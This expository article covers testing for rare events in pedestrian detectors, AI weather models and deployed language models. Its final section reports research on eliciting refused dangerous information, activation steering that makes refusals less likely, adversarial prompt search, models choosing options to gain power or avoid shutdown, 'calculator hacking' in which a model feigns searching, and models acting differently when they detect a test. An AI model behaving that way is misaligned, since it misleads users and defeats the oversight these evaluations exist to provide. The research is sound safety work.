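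Common measures of realism also penalise rarity. The Fréchet video distance compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones, and a lower score is better. The *Drive&Gen* videos scored 40 with unchanged conditions, 151 for rain and 493 for night. The researchers judged the videos about equally realistic, but rain and night scored badly because they were uncommon in the real set. Automatic judges also have biases. A Gemini model gave its highest realism score to Cityscapes-Rain, which people had placed third. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) uses a jury of several models and checks whether each one favours images from its own company's generator.

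The best check on a filter is to run it on real images of the rare condition. If it rejects many of them, it is treating rare images as fake. Evaluators should also record how many frames the filter rejects at each strength of rain. In the example, they could then weight each remaining frame by 1/0.9 or 1/0.3 and recover the 20%, if the rejected frames were as hard for the detector as the remaining ones.

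### Training and testing with the same generator

A detector that has trained on a generator's fog may learn to recognise that generator's fog in particular. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* trained the same type of detector on clear images and on images with synthetic fog, then tested each version in both kinds of fog:

| Training images | Score in synthetic fog | Score in real fog |
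|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Synthetic fog, one density | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Synthetic fog, mixed densities | 0.319 | 0.059 |

In synthetic fog, the two detectors trained on it scored 21% higher than the one trained on clear weather. In 1,140 images of real fog, the clear-weather detector did slightly better than both, so a developer who relied on the synthetic test would have chosen the wrong detector. Scores on the real images were low partly because the images came from a different region and dataset, which may have hidden a small benefit from the fog training. Even so, the results don't support an improvement of 21% in real fog.

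Evaluators should therefore find out which generators produced a detector's training data and test the detector with a different one. Different generators may still share a depth model or a formula for fog, so the final comparison has to use images of real weather. Those images also have to stay out of the generator's training data. Otherwise the generator may reproduce the storms that evaluators use to check it, and its rain will seem more accurate than it would be for a new storm.

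## Testing AI weather models on extreme events

Unlike a pedestrian detector, which only has to work in heavy rain, a weather model has to predict it. Evaluators who test a weather model only on days when a storm struck are therefore selecting test cases by the outcome the model should predict, which can make a useless forecast look better than a perfect one.

### Forty years of training data

Conventional weather models solve physical equations for the motion of the atmosphere. An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the current state of the global atmosphere and predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later. It then repeats the step on its own output to forecast several days ahead. Once trained, such a model runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based one, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan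 tropical cyclones?*

Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis, which means a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The training data usually starts in 1979 and covers roughly 40 years, which is short compared with the return periods of the worst events. An event's return period is the average time between events at least as severe in the same place. A once-in-100-years storm has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. With a return period of T years and N independent years of data,

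probability of at least one event = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N.

For 40 years of data, this gives 98.5% for a once-in-10-years event, 33% for a once-in-100-years event and 4% for a once-in-1,000-years event.

These figures apply to a single place, but the training data covers the whole globe. If 100 distant regions had independent weather, about 33 of them would have had their once-in-100-years storm during those 40 years. A storm that is new to one region may therefore resemble one in the training data from another region.

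### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose storms strike a town on 5 days of the year. One forecaster warns of a storm every day. Another warns on 8 days and is right on 4 of them. A newspaper that checks only the 5 storm days would count 5 hits for the first forecaster and 4 for the second, and would miss the first forecaster's 360 false alarms.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem that a forecaster whom the public judges only after disasters does best by always predicting one. A simulation in the paper showed that forecasts of a quantity, such as temperature, have the same problem. Each simulated outcome was the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, and the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and gave it as the forecast, while an "extremist" added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the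 mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

The perfect forecaster loses there because much of an extreme outcome usually comes from its unpredictable part. In this simulation, the predictable part accounts for a third of the variance. When the outcome is 1.5, the perfect forecast averages 0.5, and when the outcome is 3, it averages 1. The shortfall averages two-thirds of the outcome, so it grows as evaluators select more extreme cases, even though nobody with the same information could forecast better.

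The general rule is to choose test cases by what is known beforehand, not by the outcome. Evaluators can select cases by place, season or forecast. For instance, they can take all the days when a model gave a 30% chance of a storm and check whether storms struck on about 30% of them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts into groups by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation.

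Choosing rainy frames to test a pedestrian detector follows the rule, because rain isn't what the detector has to predict. But the miss rate counts only real pedestrians, so a detector that reported a pedestrian everywhere would have a miss rate of zero. Evaluators therefore also have to report false alarms.

### Scoring the extremes without selecting them

Evaluators can emphasise extremes and still score every day. This requires probabilistic forecasts, which give a probability to each possible outcome. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and let y be the temperature that occurs. The continuous ranked probability score is

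CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecast that gave all its probability to the actual temperature would score 0. The threshold-weighted version adds a weight w(z):

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

If w(z) is 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it, only the forecast for temperatures above the threshold matters.

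Take a place where each day reaches either 38°C or 42°C, with a 20% chance of 42°C, and set the threshold at 40°C. Between 40°C and 42°C, F(z) is the probability that the forecaster gave to 38°C. The score is then 2 degrees times the squared error in that probability:

| Stated chance of 42°C | Score on a 42°C day | Score on a 38°C day | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0.40 |
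| 20% | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

The forecaster who always predicts 42°C scores best on hot days, but the one who states the true 20% probability has the best average over all days. Statisticians call a score proper if no forecaster can expect to improve it by stating something other than the true probabilities. The Brier score is another proper score, used for forecasts of whether an event will occur. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

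In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster had a much better threshold-weighted score (0.018) than the extremist (0.575). However, a forecaster who ignored the predictable part and gave the same distribution every time scored 0.019, so evaluators may need a great many cases to tell a good forecast of extremes from a mediocre one.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

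Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained FourCastNet, a model from NVIDIA, on ERA5 data for 1979–2015. For one version, they removed every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, because lower pressure means a stronger cyclone. This removed a quarter of the training data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones. For two more versions, they removed the strong cyclones from a single region, the western Pacific in one and the North Atlantic in the other. They trained each of these four versions, and a fifth with all the data, from five random starting points, which made 25 models.

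The study tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which it defined as those below 970 hPa in ERA5. Each forecast started from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather.

| Strong cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| All, with other data removed at random | About the same |
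| Only from other oceans | Worse, but many forecasts fell well below 970 hPa |
| None | Barely below 980 hPa |

For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full version predicted a pressure below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones first showed Lee weakening, then kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. When the researchers started that version from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it again forecast weakening. People in the storm's path would have received a forecast of a moderate cyclone, with no sign that it was unreliable.

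The results were more encouraging when the training data kept strong cyclones from other oceans. The version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 cyclones in that region. The version trained without any strong tropical cyclones was still trained on many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Such storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. The model seems to have needed examples of the same kind of storm, not just storms with equally low pressure.

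All the versions had similar average scores for global weather and for weaker cyclones. As with the pedestrian detector, a good average score did not show how well a version handled the rare case.

The control makes it very unlikely that the smaller amount of data caused the failure. The researchers also found that the forecast winds and pressures were physically inconsistent with each other near the storms' centres. The full version was no better in this respect, so the missing examples are the more likely explanation for the failure. The experiment covers one model and one type of event, and FourCastNet is older than today's leading models. Sun and colleagues expect similar models to share the weakness but call this speculation.

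### Record heat, cold and wind

A much larger test uses real record-breaking weather instead of altered training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) divided the Earth's land into 244,450 grid cells. They counted a record whenever a cell's temperature or wind speed went beyond its most extreme value for that calendar month in 1979–2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. The heat records make up about 0.09% of all cases, where a case is one cell at one time.

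The study compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' high-resolution physics-based model. Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks), and all three AI models forecast wind better at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and smaller beyond five days. The results for the test year 2018 showed the same pattern.

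The AI models forecast too few record-breaking events and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit cap on forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data, and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

The researchers acknowledge that selecting cases by observed records risks the forecaster's dilemma, so they added two checks. The first compared how many records each model correctly forecast for a given proportion of false alarms, and HRES did better than each AI model. The second used only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES was again more accurate.

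### The replies of 2026

Two studies from October 2026 object that the AI models in this test gave single-value forecasts. Developers trained these models to minimise squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In the example with 38°C and 42°C, that average is 38.8°C. Even a perfect forecast of this type would never exceed 40°C, and it would be 3.2 degrees too low on every 42°C day. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing such an average with HRES, which forecasts a single physically possible course of the weather, confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

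This objection explains the missing records well, and also why errors grow with the margin, as they did for the perfect forecaster in the simulation. It doesn't fully explain why HRES had the smaller errors. Suppose a physics-based model picked one of the two temperatures at random, with the right probabilities. On 42°C days, it would be right a fifth of the time and 4 degrees too low otherwise, for a mean squared error of 12.8, compared with 10.2 for the average forecast. So HRES must have had some other advantage on record days, such as better information or a tendency to forecast higher temperatures on those days. On record days in 2022, HRES was above the average of the European Centre's set of physics-based forecasts more than 80% of the time, whereas a random pick would be above it about half the time.

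Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible weather. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They set the thresholds from earlier data and scored every case. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

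They also counted the records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble:

| Ensemble | Records it missed entirely | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 14% |

The corrected physics-based ensemble missed slightly fewer records than the AI ensembles, but it also forecast about 1.4 times as many records as occurred. It would rank first in an evaluation that used only observed records, but it ranks behind both AI ensembles on the Brier score, which also counts false alarms.

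In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four AI ensembles with a physics-based ensemble, using thresholds at and beyond the old record. With the threshold at the record, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores for heat two days ahead were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's. They were 55% to 62% better when the threshold was two standard deviations higher, where the standard deviation measures how much the monthly extremes vary from year to year.

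The larger advantage is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 28 cases of heat that extreme occurred, and some probably came from the same heatwave. Much of the gain came from days without a record. The physics-based ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred and lost points for the false alarms. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but it doesn't show that the AI ensembles would forecast the next extraordinary heatwave. The evidence for cold is stronger. There were 203 cases at the same distance beyond the record, and all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one on the records that occurred. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI ensemble did worse than the physics-based one at every threshold.

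### Which record of the weather is true?

The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022, and 795,818 in the starting conditions that the European Centre uses for HRES. Only 317,268 cases were in both. When scored against the HRES data, the AI ensembles clearly did better than the physics-based ensemble. When scored against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC, though not at noon.

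Observations from weather stations are a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. These improvements are smaller than those on the HRES data.

The same problem affects the earlier test. Zhang and colleagues scored the main AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own data, as is usual. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the same dataset to score every model. With ERA5, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on ERA5's heat and cold records, but with the HRES data, HRES did best. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset. The evidence against single-value AI models is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

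Studies also define "extreme" differently. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI models were marginally better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events, which are far more common than record-breaking events.

### Benchmarks of extreme weather

*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a common set of cases and scores. The cases are heatwaves, severe freezes, outbreaks of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring floods) from 2020 to 2024. Where possible, the benchmark compares forecasts with observations instead of a reanalysis. The scores include measures that matter to the people affected, such as where and when a cyclone reaches land, or how warm it stays at night during a heatwave, since people need to cool down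 then.

The researchers selected many of the events by outcome, using disaster databases, news reports and the scientific literature. To reduce the resulting bias, known as the forecaster's dilemma, they added "marginal" days for heatwaves, freezes and thunderstorms, on which a model should not predict a major event. All the AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES on marginal days, but they generally predicted too much severe thunderstorm weather on days without a major outbreak.

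In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, only one of three AI models, AIFS, predicted the highest temperature better than HRES at every lead time. None beat HRES on the lowest temperature. A developer can use a case like this to look for a fault, but can't tell from one heatwave how often the fault occurs.

The benchmark has no marginal days for cyclones or atmospheric rivers, and its first version scores only single-value forecasts. Its mix of events also doesn't reflect their true frequencies. Evaluators can't correct for this with importance weights, because nobody knows how likely each event was to enter the collection. Scoring every day of a year against thresholds set in advance, as the two October studies did, avoids this problem but yields few examples of the rarest events, so the two designs complement each other.

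All 98 tropical cyclones in the benchmark reached land. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones and found that two models in everyday use had a larger advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than globally. This is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment because these models' training data still included strong cyclones.

Unusual behaviour can make a storm hard to predict even when its strength does not. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tropical cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but not the paths of typhoons that turned suddenly. A sudden turn is an outcome, so this comparison also needs a count of the sudden turns that each model predicted but that didn't happen.

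### Rare in one place or new to the model

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble weather in the model's training data. In a stable climate, this January would have a 1 in 40 chance of being hotter than the previous 39, so each place would set a heat record for some month about once every three years. Similar weather will often have occurred elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions. Conversely, a new combination of familiar temperatures and winds might be unlike anything in the training data without breaking any records.

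How well an AI weather model forecasts an extreme event therefore seems to depend on whether its training data includes a similar event anywhere. FourCastNet could partly forecast strong cyclones when its training data included them only in another ocean, but not when the data included none. The tests on local records mix events that have a similar training example with events that don't, in unknown proportions.

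Critics and defenders of AI forecasts disagree mainly about how well the models perform beyond that boundary. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have similar trouble, because they learn from the same 40 years of data. They want weather services to keep running physics-based models alongside AI models, and they suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that the AI ensembles may have this weakness, but reply that they currently forecast record heat no worse than the physics-based ensemble. Their results cover one variable in one year.

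Both positions could be right, since an AI ensemble may give better forecasts of most records and still fail in a storm stronger than any in its training data. To test this, researchers could retrain a probabilistic model without the strongest events of one type, then score its forecasts on every day of the test years. Wessel and colleagues suggest this kind of retraining as a useful next step. It would take a lot of computing time, since even one FourCastNet model took about a week to train on four processors.

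## Testing language models for rare behaviour in ordinary use

A popular chatbot answers millions of queries a day, so even very improbable responses occur. The formula for the chance of a rare storm applies here too. If an unwanted response has probability p per query and the queries are independent, the probability of at least one in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing the response. Ten million queries in ordinary use will almost certainly produce it, about ten times on average. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million response would appear about 2,500 times a day.

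A response can be rare because few users send the query that leads to it, or because the model seldom gives that response to a common query. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually pick each token at random from a list of weighted options, so the same query can get different responses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The failure probability in ordinary use is then another weighted sum:

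failure probability = (share of query 1 × its elicitation probability) + (share of query 2 × its elicitation probability) + …

Many elicitation probabilities are small but not zero. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged the responses, and even a low error rate could distort the results because there were so many responses. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one false hit. Olmo's lower figure suggests that the judge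 wrongly flagged responses less often than that, at least for Olmo.

### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast failures that have not yet occurred in testing. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log(1/n) = a × ψ + b, where 1/n is the proportion of queries that score at least ψ.
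4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, for which the line in step 3 is a good approximation at high scores.

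Suppose the fitted line puts the top 1% of queries at an elicitation probability of 10^−6 or more, and the top 0.1% at 10^−4 or more. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies the exponent by two-thirds:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

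None of the 1,000 test queries is likely to produce the response in a few attempts. But the company should expect one query in 100,000 to produce it about once in 60 attempts.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all designed to extract information that a model should withhold. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, using two Claude models and the base models from which they were trained. In most of these experiments, the unwanted behaviour was one particular sentence or keyword, whose probability can be computed without drawing thousands of responses. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. The average errors, in powers of ten, were these:

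| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Proportion of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one unwanted output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method is therefore usually informative but occasionally useless, and a developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts to trust. It tends to err on the safer side, underestimating the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

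A second experiment is closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model to set it up as, for example, a sales or medical assistant. They then asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option more likely than the other, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, but the advantage over the log-normal method was small. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

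The longest extrapolations extended the line by a factor of about 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far but could not check. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. In the first experiment, every query was an attempt to extract dangerous information, so the forecast is for a given number of such attempts, not of all messages. If one message in a million is such an attempt, 2.5 billion messages a day would include 2,500 attempts, and reaching 100,000 attempts would take 40 days.

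### Measuring very small probabilities

Step 1 takes a lot of computation when the unwanted behaviour can take many forms, because testers then have to sample responses and count how many show the behaviour. By the formula for plain simulation, measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% requires a million responses to a single query.

In 2026, several groups have reduced the number of responses this requires. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing responses from an altered version of the model. They shift a copy's internal activations in a direction that makes refusals less likely, blend the result with the original model, and weight each response to correct for the change in its probability. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses.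 They also found that rewording a query, with no intent to deceive the model, could change the probability that it elicits the behaviour by several powers of ten, so a precise estimate for one wording is poor evidence about another.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained the altered copy to produce the rare output more often, and held back the training when the importance weights became too uneven. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In the group of events that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for probabilities below one in 10 million, with training included. The two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes a great many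 responses.

Liu and colleagues' method does not need an altered copy of the model. It resembles splitting, which copies the simulated drives that come closest to a collision. The method starts many responses at once, pauses them at intervals, and groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in the unwanted behaviour. It then copies texts in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. Suppose 2 of 1,000 texts are in a group that seems likely to show the behaviour, and each text has a weight of 0.001. If the method replaces them with 20 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.0001, so the group's total stays at 0.002. To estimate the probability of the behaviour, the method adds up the weights of the finished responses that show it. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the texts are grouped, although a poor grouping makes it less precise. Testers can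 also reuse the responses if they later change the definition of the behaviour.

The best method for estimating the probability of a rare output depends on whether an overestimate or an underestimate would do more harm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs leading to the output often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for evidence of safety. The researchers' own method was often the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, as a developer might when checking for catastrophic failures.

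### Searching for the worst query

Testers can also search for a query that makes the model fail. Some programs adjust a prompt step by step to raise the probability of the unwanted output, and some researchers fine-tune the model until it shows the behaviour. Jones and colleagues compare search with forecasting and point out that search can be wrong in two ways.

Searching for inputs that make a model fail can find failures that would almost never occur in ordinary use. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. If a search finds a string of ten unrelated tokens that defeats a model's safeguards, practically nobody will type it by accident. Yang and colleagues say of attacks on models in general that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

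A search program can also miss failures that users will encounter, because it explores the wrong kind of input or stops before reaching the worst query. For instance, a program that only adds strings to the end of a request would not find a failure that appears after a long, friendly conversation.

Search is still worthwhile, especially against misuse. People who want to misuse a model also search for strings that work, and once one of them publishes such a string, others can copy it. The string may then go from almost never appearing in queries to appearing thousands of times a day. Search also gives engineers a concrete failure to fix. And it doesn't assume that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a straight line, an assumption that could fail if a model misbehaves only in response to one unusual phrase.

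Forecasts can make a search more efficient. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. The forecasts picked the more successful option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

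### Scenarios built from conflicting values

A model can behave badly because its instructions conflict. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models wrote a query for each pair that forced a choice between the two values, then rewrote it so that the user seemed to favour one side. The researchers selected more than 300,000 varied scenarios and gave them to twelve models from four companies. They scored how strongly each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. Most of the models disagreed in more than 70,000 scenarios.

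They then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, which describes how its models should behave. Three models judged the responses by majority vote, and ambiguous responses counted as failures. One judge, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five models tested.

| Scenarios | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
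| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five models failed together about five times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly. Across finer levels of disagreement, the rate of joint failure rose from 0.7% to 9.7%, a factor of more than 13. The usual summary of "5 to 13 times more violations" refers to these joint failures. The rate at which at least one model failed rose by a factor of only about 3.4.

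When all five responses fail, the specification may contradict itself, because five very different responses would normally include an acceptable one. For example, models must assume good intentions but also withhold risky information, so any response to a request with both legitimate and harmful uses may break a rule. But the rates depend heavily on the judges, who agreed only about 70% of the time. If a single judge's objection counts as a failure, the rate rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

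Nobody knows how often these scenarios occur in real use. The values came from real conversations, but drawing pairs at random discards information about how often each value arises and which values arise together. A conflict that users encounter every hour is as likely to be drawn as one that nobody has ever encountered. The rewriting and the selection for disagreement then move the scenarios further from ordinary use. Without a base probability for each scenario, evaluators can't calculate importance weights, so they can't include the 5.1% in the weighted sum. The test is good for finding faults in a specification, and evaluators could search usage logs to learn which faults matter most.

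### Replaying real conversations

Usage logs show directly how common each kind of request is. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took a random sample of recent conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next response, and a grader model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Requests appear in such a sample about as often as they do in ordinary use, so the rate of misbehaviour in the sample is a forecast of the rate after release. The researchers measured the same rates in real use once the models were released. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models.

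For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, replaying predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, replaying was correct 84% of the time.

Predicting the size of the rates was harder. In 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replaying was more accurate than assuming the rate would stay the same, but its average score was no better. Rates changed by at least half in 11 categories, and replaying was more accurate in 8 of those. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast of no change would probably also correlate strongly, because some misbehaviours are thousands of times as common as others.

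The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its real responses. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

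Outside researchers can't use private logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. The predicted rates of misalignment were, on average, within about a factor of three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times as large for six categories tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, as for the other categories. WildChat contains almost no agentic work.

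Replaying conversations is also unlikely to reveal the rarest failures. A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of showing a failure only if it occurs in at least 0.003% of conversations. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and weighting the results to correct for this, but they haven't yet tested the method. They also want developers to keep using stress tests for such failures, particularly when a new model can do things that users never asked for in the old conversations.

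### Why conversations are harder to test than weather

There is no agreed list of conditions for conversations as there is for weather, where heavy rain is defined in millimetres an hour and gauges record how often it falls. Evaluators could count queries about medicine or queries in Welsh, but rewording a query within one category can change its elicitation probability more than moving to another category would. Replaying avoids this problem because evaluators sample conversations without sorting them first, though they still need a list of misbehaviours to count. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1, but that is one fairly common behaviour, so it is little evidence of how well the audit would find rare ones.

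Users also adapt to the model, whereas rain doesn't change when a company releases a better detector. Suppose a prompt makes a model fail half the time and appears in one message in a billion. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it causes about one failure a day. If a website publishes the prompt and its share rises to one in a million, it causes 1,250. Ordinary users change their habits too, for instance by giving a more capable model longer tasks. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompts may explain part of this. Evaluators can reweight their results for a new mix of queries, as they would for a rainier city, but only if the old sample contains queries of the new kind.

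Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and respond differently. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and a larger sample won't correct this error.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by asking GPT-5.2 whether complete transcripts came from evaluations. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In the traditional alignment tests, the tested model's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Results for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones on every measure of this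 kind.

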